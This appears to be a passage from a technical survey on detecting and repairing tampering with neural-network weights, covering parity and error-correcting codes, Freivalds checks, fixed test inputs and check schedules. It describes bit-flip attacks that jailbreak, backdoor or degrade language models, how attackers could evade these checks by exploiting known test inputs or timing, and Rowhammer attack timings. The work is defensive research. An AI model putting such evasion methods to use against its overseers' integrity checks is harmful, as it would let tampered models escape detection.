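The designs described so far exist as simulations or partial prototypes. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, by Maji, Lee and colleagues, presents a small chip, manufactured in 2023, that checks its weights without storing any tags. The chip is intended for a smart card that recognises its owner's thumbprint, where an attacker might disturb the card with electromagnetic pulses.

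The operator replaces the lowest bit of each 8-bit weight with a parity bit for the other seven. Parity alone is easy to evade, so the operator also encrypts the weights in blocks of 64. Each block is arranged in eight rows, with all 64 lowest bits in one row, all the next-lowest bits in another, and so on up to the sign bits. The operator encrypts the rows with Craft, a lightweight cipher that works on 64 bits at a time and also takes the memory address as an input. The chip decrypts each block as it arrives and checks the parity of all 64 weights.

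If an attacker flips one encrypted bit, the whole row decrypts to unpredictable bits. About half of the 64 weights then have a wrong bit and fail the parity check. A change confined to one row is always detected, because two different encrypted rows always decrypt to different bits, so at least one weight has the wrong parity. If the attacker changes several rows, the change goes undetected only if the errors cancel in all 64 weights, which happens with a probability of about 2^−64.

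Maji and colleagues tried to disturb the model 100,000 times, and the chip detected every attempt. This agrees with the theory, but the tests alone could not distinguish a miss rate of 2^−64 from one of 1 in 50,000. The added circuits, which also detect faults in the computation, increased the chip's area by 5.9% and its energy per operation by 37%.

The scheme works well for a small 8-bit model. Losing the lowest bit had almost no effect on accuracy, and the chip reads no additional data. It would suit 4-bit weights much less, because each weight would keep only 8 of its 16 possible values. The published design also has no version number, so an attacker could restore an old block at the same address unless the operator changes the key with every new model.

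### SANAI and what its key protects

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues published a scheme in *SANAI* (November 2026) that repairs weights as well as detecting changes. It uses BCH codes, which are error-correcting codes that can repair a chosen number of bit flips. In the version for language models, each codeword covers the top four bits of 12 weights (48 bits) and has 88 parity bits, enough to repair any 12 flips. The defender stores the parity bits in the lowest bits of other layers, where small changes hardly matter, so the model doesn't grow. This leaves room to protect at most about 48% of the weights, so the defender chooses the most sensitive layers.

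A secret key determines which weights share a codeword and masks the hidden parity bits. The grouping matters more than the masking. On ResNet-18, an attack that flipped 500 bits reduced accuracy to 10.1%. The version of the code used in this test could repair up to four errors per codeword. When neighbouring weights shared a codeword, 22 codewords exceeded that limit, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. With secret grouping, the same flips put at most three errors in any codeword, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

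SANAI also repaired the damage from SilentStriker, the attack that leaves a language model fluent but wrong. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 160 flips had lowered the score on a general-knowledge test from 70% to 37%, and SANAI restored it to 70%. An attacker who flips only sign bits cannot overload the language-model version, because each codeword contains only 12 sign bits. On a smaller model, an attacker who knew the grouping needed about 600 errors to do the damage that 26 flips did without protection. When the grouping was secret, SANAI repaired the damage from attacks with up to 1,300 errors.

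Rahaman and colleagues report that accuracy stays close to normal even when 12% of the bits in the protected layers flip. That tolerance is relevant to chips that run at very low voltage. Rowhammer flipped only about 0.0014% of bits on the A6000, so the choice of which weights to protect matters more against that attack. When SANAI protected only a tenth of ResNet-18 on a harder image set, it repaired every codeword, but accuracy remained at 1.5% because the attack had also hit the unprotected layers. Most of the tests also assume no errors in the layers that hold the parity.

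The circuit that Rahaman and colleagues designed is much simpler than the software. It checks the weights in blocks of 16 on their way from memory to the arithmetic units, using a weaker code with 14 parity bits. If a block fails the check, the circuit raises a flag and leaves the repair to the software. A correcting version would have needed a buffer for the whole model, and it would have repaired nearly half of the badly damaged blocks incorrectly. Nobody has manufactured the detecting circuit yet, but according to design software it adds 0.41% to the area of a small 45-nanometre accelerator and causes no delay.

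This circuit always detects up to four flips in the protected bits of a block and misses about one in 16,000 random larger changes. But an attacker who knows the code can evade it with as few as five flips. As with a CRC, the check depends only on which bits have changed, and the secret mask on the parity bits cancels out. The circuit also lacks the software version's secret grouping, because it checks neighbouring weights together. The key therefore protects the software version as long as it stays secret, but adds little protection to the circuit. Rahaman and colleagues describe the scheme as fault tolerance with lightweight access control and do not claim a cryptographic guarantee.

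### What processors and accelerators on sale do

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode for the H100 encrypts data moving between the host and the GPU, but it does not encrypt the GPU's high-bandwidth memory or attach cryptographic tags to it. The memory is in the same package as the processor, so NVIDIA treats it as part of the trusted hardware, and access controls keep the host out. The only check on each read is ordinary ECC. It is less clear whether newer NVIDIA cards, AMD's Instinct cards and Google's TPUs authenticate their memory, so it is safer to assume that they do not unless the vendor says otherwise.

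Processors in host computers have moved away from counter trees. The original SGX protected only 128 megabytes of memory because the tree slowed access so much. Lee and colleagues explain that the later server version encrypts all of memory but has no hardware integrity checks or replay protection.

Intel's TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines, encrypts memory and can add a 28-bit tag to each 64-byte line, so a random change goes undetected about once in 268 million times. TDX has no counters, so an attacker with physical access to the memory could still restore an old line and its tag. That is a minor weakness for weights, which don't change while the model runs. AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypts memory, but for integrity it relies on access rules, which stop other software from writing to a protected page but don't detect a flipped bit.

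Encryption without tags changes what a Rowhammer attack can do. Intel and AMD use forms of encryption in which one flipped bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block when the chip decrypts it. If the block holds FP16 weights, eight of them become random values, each with an even chance of a magnitude of 2 or more. The attacker can no longer choose a subtle change, which makes a backdoor much harder to plant, but flipping a bit that would otherwise be harmless can now ruin the model.

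Two research proposals for ordinary server memory, SafeGuard and CSI:Rowhammer, would store a MAC in the space that now holds ECC bits. Server memory commonly has 64 such bits for each 64-byte line, so the MAC needs no additional storage or traffic. Unlike ECC, the MAC detects any number of flips. It cannot show which bits are wrong, but CSI:Rowhammer can find them by trying each of the 512 possible single flips in a line, then the 130,816 pairs, and so on until the MAC matches.

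A GPU could do the same. The A6000's ECC bytes have room for a 32-bit tag on each 64-byte block. With that tag, the three bit flips that ECC failed to detect in *GPUThor* would have had about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of going unnoticed.

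## Can the weights be checked through the computation that uses them?

The checks so far read the stored weights. A defender can instead check the results the GPU computes from them. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying weight matrices by vectors, and Freivalds published a way to verify such products in 1977. If the defender prepares the test while the weights are correct, the test also detects later changes to them.

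### Freivalds' check

A layer multiplies its weight matrix *W* by an input vector *x* to get the output *y* = *Wx*. Before the model goes into service, the defender picks a secret row vector *r* of random numbers and stores *s* = *rW*. Each time the GPU has used the layer, a checking program tests whether

*ry* = *sx*.

Correct weights always pass, because *r*(*Wx*) = (*rW*)*x*, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime *p*. The program never reads *W* again. In effect, *s* is the reference value and *r* is the key.

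Take the toy layer as a matrix with rows (5, −3) and (12, 7), and let *p* = 257 and *r* = (3, 10). Then

*s* = (3 × 5 + 10 × 12, 3 × (−3) + 10 × 7) = (135, 61).

The input (2, 1) gives the output (7, 31). Both sides of the test are 331, or 74 modulo 257. If the sign bit of the 5 flips, the first output becomes −249 and *ry* becomes −437, which is 77 modulo 257. The program raises an alarm because 77 differs from 74.

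To find the chance of a miss, let *d* be the error in the output. The check passes only if

*r*₁*d*₁ + *r*₂*d*₂ + … = 0 mod *p*.

Suppose *d*₁ is not zero. Exactly one of the *p* possible values of *r*₁ satisfies this equation, whatever the other entries of *r* are, so the check misses the error with probability 1/*p*. For the prime 2^31 − 1, that is about 1 in 2.1 billion, and a second check with another *r* squares this probability. The prime must be larger than any possible error in an output, because an error of exactly *p* would equal zero modulo *p*. A 31-bit prime is large enough for int8 weights and inputs. If *r* contains no zeros, the check always detects an error in a single output, so it detects any single bit flip that affects the result.

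The table gives the work for one input to an 8,192 by 8,192 int8 layer, where each number in *r* and *s* takes 4 bytes.

| | Multiplications | Data read besides *x* and *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Computing *Wx* | 67.1 million | 64 MiB |
| Checking it with a stored *s* | 16,384 | 64 KiB |
| Checking it with a fresh *r* | 67.1 million | 64 MiB |

The test in the last row requires the program to compute *rW* again, which takes as much work as repeating the product, as Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick*. More seriously, the test would miss altered weights. The program would compute *rW* from the weights now in memory, so both sides of the test would contain the same alteration and match.

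The check also misses altered weights that don't change the output for the current input. With the input (1, 1), flipping the sign bits of both the 5 and the −3 leaves the first output at 2, because −123 + 125 = 5 − 3. The program will very probably raise an alarm the first time these weights produce a wrong output.

### Why both *r* and *s* must stay secret

Someone who knows *r* can alter the weights without changing *s*. In the toy layer, replacing the first column (5, 12) with (15, 9) gives 3 × 15 + 10 × 9 = 135, the same as before, so the altered layer passes the check for every input.

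If the attacker knows the weights, the defender has to keep *s* secret as well as *r*, because *s* = *rW* is a set of linear equations for *r*. In the toy layer, two equations determine the two unknowns. The defender therefore can't store *s* unencrypted next to the weights, although they could store a MAC tag that way.

An older method, algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), uses no secret. Huang and Abraham introduced it in 1984 to catch hardware errors in matrix arithmetic. In its simplest form, *r* consists only of ones, so *s* holds the sum of each column. Flipping the sign bits of the −3 and the 7 turns the second column into (125, −121), and its sum is still 4. ABFT misses this pair of flips for every input, while the secret vector (3, 10) reveals it whenever the second input is not zero. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*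 (2017) adds that larger matrices have more undetectable error patterns, because the number of entries grows with the square of the width while the number of sums grows only in proportion to the width.

Fixed sums work well against random faults. Li, Huang and colleagues tested them on int8 matrices at Facebook in *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (2021). They summed the weights once, in advance, because sums of the inputs would not reveal errors in the weights. To save time, they kept each sum modulo 127. They then flipped one random weight bit in each of 2,800 runs, and the check detected 2,663 of the flips (95.11%). It raised no false alarms in 2,800 clean runs. It missed only the flips where the matching input was 0, 127 or 254, because the error was then a multiple of 127. A larger modulus would remove the misses at 127 and 254. The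 check slowed the multiplication by less than 20% for all 28 matrix shapes, and by less than 10% for 17 of them.

### From Slalom to language models

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used Freivalds' check to run image classifiers on an untrusted GPU. An enclave, a program protected by Intel's SGX, kept *r* and *s*. It sent the matrix multiplications to the GPU, checked the results and did the operations between them itself, which were about 1.5% of the work for VGG16. The enclave no longer needed the weights, so its data shrank from 550 to 36 megabytes, well within SGX's limit.

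This was 6 to 20 times as fast as running the whole classifier in the enclave. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so the protection cut the GPU's speed by more than half. Tramèr and Boneh converted weights and inputs to integers and worked modulo 2^24 − 3, which reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They showed that reusing *r* for *n* checks raises the chance of missing a forged result at most *n*-fold. With a 24-bit prime, that bound becomes useless after about 17 million forged results, but an operator who investigates the first alarm will never see that many.

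*SecNDP* (Xiong, Ke and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to memory chips that do some of the arithmetic themselves. The processor requests a weighted sum of matrix rows from the memory and must verify the result without fetching the rows. Each row's tag is the polynomial hash described earlier, modulo 2^127 − 1. The hash is linear, so the tag of a weighted sum of rows is the same weighted sum of their tags. This is Freivalds' check with the powers of one secret number in place of a random vector. The key is shorter, but the chance of a forgery rises from 1/*p* to *m*/*p* for rows of *m* numbers. With 1,024 numbers per row, that chance stays below 2^−64 even after 2^53 attempts.

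Xiong and colleagues encrypt the tags, so an attacker who reads them cannot solve for the secret, and include a version number to prevent replay. In simulations with recommendation models and medical data, their design ran up to 7.46 times as fast as an unprotected processor that fetched all the data, because it moved less data. The scheme works only with integers.

The 2026 work on language models mostly serves customers who want to know whether a remote provider ran the right model. Merbaum and colleagues remove the need for a lasting secret. They encode the outputs with an error-correcting code, which spreads one wrong output over a large share of the encoded values. Without the code, a client that checked a few random outputs would probably miss a single wrong one among thousands. If at least a quarter of the encoded values are wrong, a client that checks 75 random positions misses the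 error about once in a billion times. The client picks new positions for every check, so knowing the earlier ones doesn't help the server cheat.

The preparation uses only public data, and anyone can verify it, but the prepared data takes up at least as much space as the weights. With this data, a laptop that couldn't have run a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model itself generated 7 to 15 tokens per second from one on a remote server. The conversion to integers changed perplexity by at most 0.2%. For an operator who only worries about the memory of their own GPU, storing *r* and *s* is simpler and would take far less space, about 34 megabytes for a 70-gigabyte model.

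*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that an outside auditor who has only a cryptographic commitment to secret weights cannot compute *rW* from it. The auditor needs the weights or another kind of proof.

### Rounding leaves room for small changes

Exact checks need exact arithmetic, but most language models compute in floating point, where the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. The two sides of Freivalds' check add the same products in different orders, so they disagree slightly even when nothing is wrong, and the defender has to allow a tolerance.

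Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured how large the tolerance must be for 4,096 by 4,096 bfloat16 matrices, because the classical formula does not apply to bfloat16 matrices of that size. He multiplied 20,000 pairs of intact matrices on one GPU and set the tolerance to give about one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the finished outputs.

| Flipped bit in an output | Detected |
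|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest three fraction bits (one, two or four flips) | 0 of 600 |

The check would be much worse at detecting altered weights. The matrix entries were random numbers between −1 and 1, so a typical output was about 21 in size, and Khosla's tolerance allows a change of about 13. Flipping an output's sign usually changes it by more than that. But flipping the sign of one weight changes each output by at most 2, which the check would almost never detect. Of the bit flips possible in a single weight, it would reliably detect only those in the top exponent bit.

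Better formulas for the tolerance help somewhat. *V-ABFT* (2026) estimates it from simple statistics of the matrices, but for bfloat16 its tolerance is still 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) reports similar detection on dense language models from a test of the output's overall size that needs less computation. Neither method can detect changes smaller than its tolerance, and real faults can be that small. Khosla cites a study of 15 faulty production machines in which ABFT missed the corruption on 14, even with 32-bit numbers.

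A secret vector doesn't solve this problem. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) check the floating-point attention steps of language models with secret random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. If the tolerance is *ε* and the largest error in any row of the result has length *σ*, one check misses the error with probability at most 2Φ(*ε*/*σ*) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This bound approaches 1 as *σ* shrinks relative to *ε*, so the check can still miss small errors.

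| Error compared with tolerance | Missed by one vector, at most | Missed by four vectors, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 68% | 22% |
| 10 times as large | 8% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 100 times as large | 0.8% | 1 in 250 million |

The scheme accepts smaller errors as ordinary rounding. That is reasonable for an honest provider, but an attacker can try to keep errors within that range. The scheme can also detect a changed entry in the GPU's key-value cache, which other checks handle badly. To do this, the trusted processor keeps one number per cached value vector and updates the list as the conversation grows.

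Models that multiply int8 weights by int8 inputs don't need the tolerance, because integer sums are the same in any order. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) cites an integer scheme with two sets of checksums that adds 8.89% to the multiplication time. However, many quantised language models store weights as integers and convert them to floating point before multiplying, so they still need the tolerance.

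### Running a fixed test input

*LM-Fix* runs a fixed test input and compares the last layer's output with a stored copy. The comparison needs no tolerance because an intact model adds the same products in the same order each time, so the two outputs should match bit for bit.

The experiments flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times for each of ten models. The table shows six of the models. The slowdown assumes one test for every answer of up to 200 tokens.

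| Model and format | Detected, 1 test token | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Slowdown at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 mini, int8 | 34.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP8 | 8.1% | 68.4% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 47.6% | 84.4% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bfloat16 | 18.9% | 69.1% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B, bfloat16 | 14.2% | 65.8% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 3.4% |
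| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 1.0% |

At 200 tokens, the length the paper recommends, five of the ten models fall below the 94% given in the abstract. Longer tests do better, probably because a tiny change in a weight shows only when it changes how some later result is rounded, and more tokens give it more chances to do so.

The missed flips are mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity, so *LM-Fix* calls them "silent safe". This argument is convincing for random faults. The scheme also caught PrisonBreak, an attack that jailbreaks a language model by flipping bits, in every tested variant (5, 10, 20 and 25 flips). Those tests used a single model, and the attack was not designed to avoid detection.

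After an alarm, LM-Fix clears the cache and repeats the test, in case the error was only in the cache. If the mismatch persists, it compares each layer's output with a stored one to find the damaged layer, then locates the affected rows and columns. To restore the weights, it treats their bits as integers and solves a set of linear equations, which avoids rounding errors. It can repair up to 50 weights per layer, using stored data equal to 1.9 to 5% of the model. The paper reports that this is over 100 times as fast as reloading the model. The advantage is small on a server with an intact copy in host memory, since one 875-megabyte layer crosses the link to the GPU in about 14 milliseconds. It matters more for a device that would have to download the model again.

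### An attacker who knows the test input

The threat model in *LM-Fix* assumes an attacker who knows the model's architecture and weights, but doesn't consider one who also knows the test input and looks for changes the test won't reveal. *BitFlipScope* objects that a single fixed input leaves the model open to such attacks and may leave some weights unused. Both objections look right, and the danger does not come from the low-order bits.

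The easiest target is the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token the model can read. Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 rows, and a 200-token test reads at most 200 of them. An attacker can change any other row by any amount without affecting the test output. Liu and Tsai's change to a single word was an example. The table contains about 6.5% of this model's weights, so a 1,000-token test could not have detected 98.1% of random flips if they had been spread evenly across all the weights, including the table. The published rates must therefore largely exclude flips in the table.

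Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem. In the earlier example with 256 experts per layer, 200 tokens leave only about 0.2% of the experts unused if routing is even. Routing in real models is less even, and an attacker can find out which experts the test doesn't use.

An attacker who can write to memory may be able to change the ordinary layers undetected too. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a 200-token test supplies 200 input vectors. The test misses a change to one row of weights if the product of that change with each vector is zero. These 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns leave at least 3,896 independent ways to change the row, and the attacker could choose one that produces a large output on a trigger phrase. Rounding the new weights to the storage format could make some of the products nonzero, but with so much freedom, a workable change probably exists.

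The defender can make this much harder by drawing each test at random from a large secret pool. An attacker who can read GPU memory may still record the tests as they run, but has to find a change to the weights that passes all of them. Together, the tests in the pool should use every token and every expert.

### Getting the same bits every time

An exact comparison fails if the GPU adds up the same numbers in a different order. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that this happens on a busy server because the number of requests in a batch varies, and the GPU's programs divide long sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can then give slightly different results even when the weights are intact, so a test input that shares a batch with customers' requests would set off false alarms. *DiFR* (2025) adds that in a mixture-of-experts model, even the choice of expert can depend on the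 other requests in the batch.

Making all inference reproducible is possible but can be slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes kernels from Thinking Machines Lab that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. They gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, but the first version cut throughput by about 61.5%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that sets the order of addition from the matrix shape alone, so results match for batches of 1 to 64 and on different GPUs.

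A weight check only needs the test itself to be reproducible, so the operator can run it alone, with a fixed batch size and a fixed choice of kernels. Ordinary software is often repeatable under those conditions. Khosla ran 44 kinds of operation repeatedly on one GPU and got identical bits each time. That result holds for one combination of hardware and software, and after an update the test's output may no longer match the stored values. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) examines pairs of programs that are each perfectly repeatable but give different results from each other.

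### Checking answers or checking bytes

A tag over the stored bytes and a check on the computation guarantee different things.

| | Freivalds' check, integers, secret *r* | Fixed test input | MAC tag over stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weight that affects the current answer | Detected at once | Detected if it also affects the test | Detected at the next pass |
| Altered weight that nothing has used yet | Missed until it matters | Missed unless the test uses it | Detected at the next pass |
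| Brief error in the cache or arithmetic | Detected in multiplications | Usually missed | Missed |
| Weights stored in a new order | Same reference value | May need a new one | Needs a new one |

For an int8 model, Freivalds' check gives the more useful guarantee, because it covers the weights as they are used and the operator can withhold a wrong answer. But it covers only the matrix multiplications, so the embedding table, the normalisation weights and the steps between layers need a separate check.

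A fixed test input adds little overhead, but a polynomial MAC takes a similar amount of time and detects more changes. Like a full pass, the test makes the GPU read all of a dense model's weights, which takes about 9 milliseconds for the 70-gigabyte model. The arithmetic for 200 tokens adds another 7 milliseconds if it doesn't overlap with the reading. The MAC takes about 11 milliseconds. Unlike the MAC, the test can miss changes to low-order bits or to weights used only for tokens that aren't in the test input. The test's advantages are that it needs no special GPU program and also checks the inference code.

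Freivalds' check takes almost no extra time on the GPU, but an attacker who can read GPU memory can then get *r* and *s*. Running the check on the host avoids this but requires copying every layer's inputs and outputs there. For the 70-gigabyte model, that means copying roughly 43 megabytes per token, which takes 0.7 milliseconds over the link, compared with 9 milliseconds to generate the token. With 100 requests in a batch, the copying takes 67 milliseconds per step, while the GPU needs 17.5 milliseconds.

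The host must also compute the steps between the multiplications, as Slalom's enclave did. Otherwise an attacker who has changed the GPU's code could send the host a correct output and continue the computation with a different one.

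## How often must the check run?

A check can detect an altered weight only when it next reads that weight, and until then the model keeps using it to answer requests. The exposure window is the time between the alteration and its detection.

Suppose a server starts *λ* answers per second, each answer takes *L* seconds, and a full pass over the weights runs every *T* seconds. A change at a random moment waits *T*/2 seconds for the next pass on average, and *T* seconds at most. The change also affects the *λL* answers that the model was already writing. The expected number of affected answers is therefore

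*λ*(*T*/2 + *L*),

and the largest possible number is *λ*(*T* + *L*).

The busy server from the earlier examples works on 100 requests at a time and takes 8.75 seconds for an answer of 500 tokens, so it starts about 11.4 answers per second. With one pass per minute, a change affects about 440 answers on average and 790 at most. With one pass per hour, it affects about 20,700 on average and 41,200 at most. The average is the right figure for random faults, but the maximum is safer for attacks, because an attacker who knows the schedule can change the weights just after a pass. A backdoor affects only the requests that contain its trigger, but the attacker can send many of those.

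How soon an alarm comes also depends on how often the results of the check are collected. *ERASMUS* (2017), a scheme for unattended devices that measure their own memory, has separate settings for the time between measurements and the time between collections. If a GPU hashes its weights every minute but another machine collects the results once an hour, the alarm can come up to an hour late.

### Four schedules

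The table compares four schedules on the busy server, assuming that altered weights stay altered until the check reads them.

| Schedule | Longest exposure | Altered answers, at most | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at loading | Until the next restart, perhaps 30 days | About 30 million | One pass |
| Once a minute | 60 seconds | About 790 | 0.015 to 0.3% of the GPU's time |
| Before each answer is released | Until the answer is complete and checked | None released | A delay before each answer |
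| On every read | None | None | A chip with checking circuits |

A check at loading confirms that the GPU received the right weights but doesn't detect later changes. Checking at fixed intervals takes little computation but lets some altered answers reach users before the next check.

To protect every answer, the check has to run after the model has written the answer and before the user sees it, because an earlier check would miss a change that happened while the model was writing. *LM-Fix* runs its test input at this point by default, though it can also run it every few minutes.

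On a busy server, one pass over the weights covers every answer that was complete when the pass began, so the server can hold finished answers until the next full pass ends. Many services show text as the model writes it and would have to delay the whole stream by the same amount.

### Checking a little at a time

A full pass at top speed can interrupt inference. If a cryptographic hash of all the weights takes 180 milliseconds and inference stops until it finishes, each user's text pauses for the time it takes to generate about ten tokens. A rolling pass avoids this by continuously hashing a few blocks at a time and starting over when it reaches the end.

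A rolling pass that uses 1% of a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second reads 80 gigabytes per second and covers a 70-gigabyte model in about 0.9 seconds. The table shows the effect of other bandwidth shares on the busy server.

| Share of bandwidth | Time to cover the model | Affected answers, average | Affected answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 s | 105 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 8.75 s | 150 | 200 |
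| 0.01% | 87.5 s | 600 | 1,100 |

Using more than 1% hardly reduces these numbers, because the model was already writing 100 of the affected answers when the weights changed. A server that sends only finished answers can discard the unfinished ones after an alarm, so with the 1% setting it sends at most ten altered answers. If it also holds each finished answer for 0.9 seconds, it sends none, because the rolling pass has read every block again by then.

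Hashing can take a much larger share of the GPU's arithmetic capacity than of its bandwidth. By the operation counts given earlier, hashing 80 gigabytes per second takes about 1.2% of the arithmetic capacity with a polynomial MAC, 5% with BLAKE3 and 14% with SHA-256. An operator who wants SHA-256 could hash at a tenth of that speed and accept a window of nearly nine seconds.

### The gap between check and use

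Holding back answers works only if the altered weights are still in memory when the check reads them. An attacker who can write to memory could alter a block, let the model answer one request, and restore the original bytes before the next check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the example of sensors that measure a city's electricity use. Malware could report false readings all day and restore the original program just before a daily check.

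Restoring the weights is much harder for an attacker who has only Rowhammer. Of the eight weak cells in *GPUHammer*, six flipped from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. Hammering one of these cells again would not restore its old value.

An attacker who can write to memory can easily evade a check that runs on a predictable schedule. If the rolling pass reads the blocks in a fixed order, the attacker can alter a block just after the pass has read it and restore it just before the pass returns. The altered block then stays in memory for almost 0.9 seconds, long enough to generate about 100 tokens when the model serves a single user. The attacker can repeat this indefinitely without setting off an alarm.

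*ERASMUS* suggests irregular intervals for this reason. For weights, the program could choose each block at random, independently of its earlier choices. At 80 gigabytes per second, it would still read any given block every 0.875 seconds on average, but the attacker couldn't tell when. It would detect a change that lasts *t* seconds with probability

1 − e^(−*t*/0.875).

That is 99.3% for a change that lasts through a 500-token answer to a single user (4.4 seconds), but only 1% for a change that lasts for one token. Altering a single token is sometimes enough to change the meaning of an answer, for example by turning a "no" into a "yes".

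Choosing blocks at random leaves some unchecked for a long time. After 0.875 seconds, the program has not yet checked about 37% of the blocks, and after 8.75 seconds it has still not checked about one in 22,000. A sensible compromise is to use half the bandwidth for a rolling pass and half for random blocks. The rolling pass then covers the whole model every 1.75 seconds, and the attacker can't predict which blocks the program will choose at random.

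Even a random schedule fails if the attacker can tell that a check is about to start. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out that malware that doesn't know the schedule can still erase itself when a request for a check arrives. A hashing program that runs all the time avoids this warning, but it should choose each block just before hashing it, since an attacker who can read GPU memory could read a list prepared in advance. These measures don't help if the attacker can change the hashing program itself.

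De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues instead propose a small circuit that records the time of the last write to program memory. The device includes this time in its MAC, so the verifier learns of a change even if the malware has since erased itself. If the time hasn't changed since the last good check, the device doesn't need to read the memory again. The idea would suit weights, because nothing should write to them during inference. However, a Rowhammer flip is not a write, so the circuit wouldn't record it, and the defender would still have to hash the weights.

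### Random samples of the weights

Sometimes a full pass is impractical, for instance because the defender doesn't trust the GPU's hashing program and has to copy the weights to another machine. The defender can check a random sample of blocks instead.

Suppose the sample contains a fraction *f* of all blocks and an attack has altered *k* of them. The sample misses any one altered block with probability 1 − *f*, and it misses all of them with probability of about (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of detection is therefore about

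1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Altered blocks | 1% sample | 10% sample | 50% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% | Practically certain |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | Practically certain | Practically certain |

This calculation is well known from research on cloud storage. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) wanted customers to be able to check, without downloading their files, that a storage company still had them. A longer version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives an example in which the company has corrupted 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks. Checking 460 random blocks reveals this with more than 99% probability. The number of blocks needed depends on the corrupted share and hardly at all on the size of the file. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud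 Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) relies on the same principle.

Spot checks suit storage because a company that wants to save space has to delete a lot of data. An attack on weights can change far less. If an operator's server loads the wrong version of a model, nearly every block differs and a few samples will reveal it. But SilentStriker needed only 50 bit flips to ruin a model's ability to do mathematics, and SBFA needed only one. A 1% sample would miss all 50 flips about 60% of the time if they were in separate blocks, and would miss the single flip 99% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues warn that spot checks "cannot detect corruption of small parts of the data".

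Their remedy is an error-correcting code. Curtmola, Khan and Burns (2008), in *Robust Remote Data Checking*, divide the file into groups of blocks and add a few redundant blocks to each group. They hide which blocks belong together, so an attacker must corrupt many blocks across the file to destroy data permanently, and random samples will then detect the damage. If the attacker corrupts only a few blocks, the owner can reconstruct them. In the experiments by Ateniese and colleagues, a code of this kind reduced the chance of a successful attack from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

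This remedy doesn't work for weights in use. The owner of a stored file can repair it before reading it, but a GPU computes with whatever is in memory. A single flipped bit does harm as soon as the GPU uses it, even if the defender could repair it later. The code would help only if the GPU corrected each block before using it, as ECC does for single flips.

Checking a fresh random 1% sample every second finds a single altered block after 100 seconds on average. A rolling pass at the same rate finds it after 50 seconds on average and never takes more than 100. It is also slightly faster when many blocks are altered. For changes that stay in place, a rolling pass is therefore the better use of the same bandwidth, and the only advantage of random samples is that an attacker cannot predict them.

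### How quickly can an attacker change a weight?

*LM-Fix* argues that longer intervals between checks are safe because, in recent research on GPUs, it took about 30 hours per memory bank to induce an effective bit flip. That figure comes from *GPUHammer*, where it is the time taken to search a whole bank for weak cells. Lin and colleagues hammered each pattern for only 128 milliseconds before moving on.

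An attacker can search for weak cells in their own memory, without touching the victim's weights, then free that memory so that the serving software places the model there. The attacker hammers the chosen cell only after that. GPUs that several customers share in turn often give each customer 250 milliseconds at a time, which Lin and colleagues consider long enough to induce flips. In their attack on image classifiers, each attempt took about 36 seconds, and eight attempts, or about five minutes, were enough to ruin the models.

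*GPUThor* separates the two stages more clearly. Lin and colleagues timed attacks on the GPU's page tables, and these attacks follow much the same steps as an attack on weights.

| Hammering method and card | Preparation | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer*, A6000, ECC off | 21.9 hours | 18 seconds |
| *GPUThor*, A6000, ECC off | 48 seconds | 18 seconds |
| *GPUThor*, A5000, ECC off | 24 seconds | 12 seconds |
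| *GPUThor*, A6000, ECC on | About 4 days | Under 2 minutes |

The newer method makes preparation about 1,600 times as fast on the A6000 but leaves the final stage unchanged. On the A5000, it found up to 3,584 flips per hour, about one per second. ECC makes preparation slow again, because the attacker has to find combinations of two or three weak bits without being detected.

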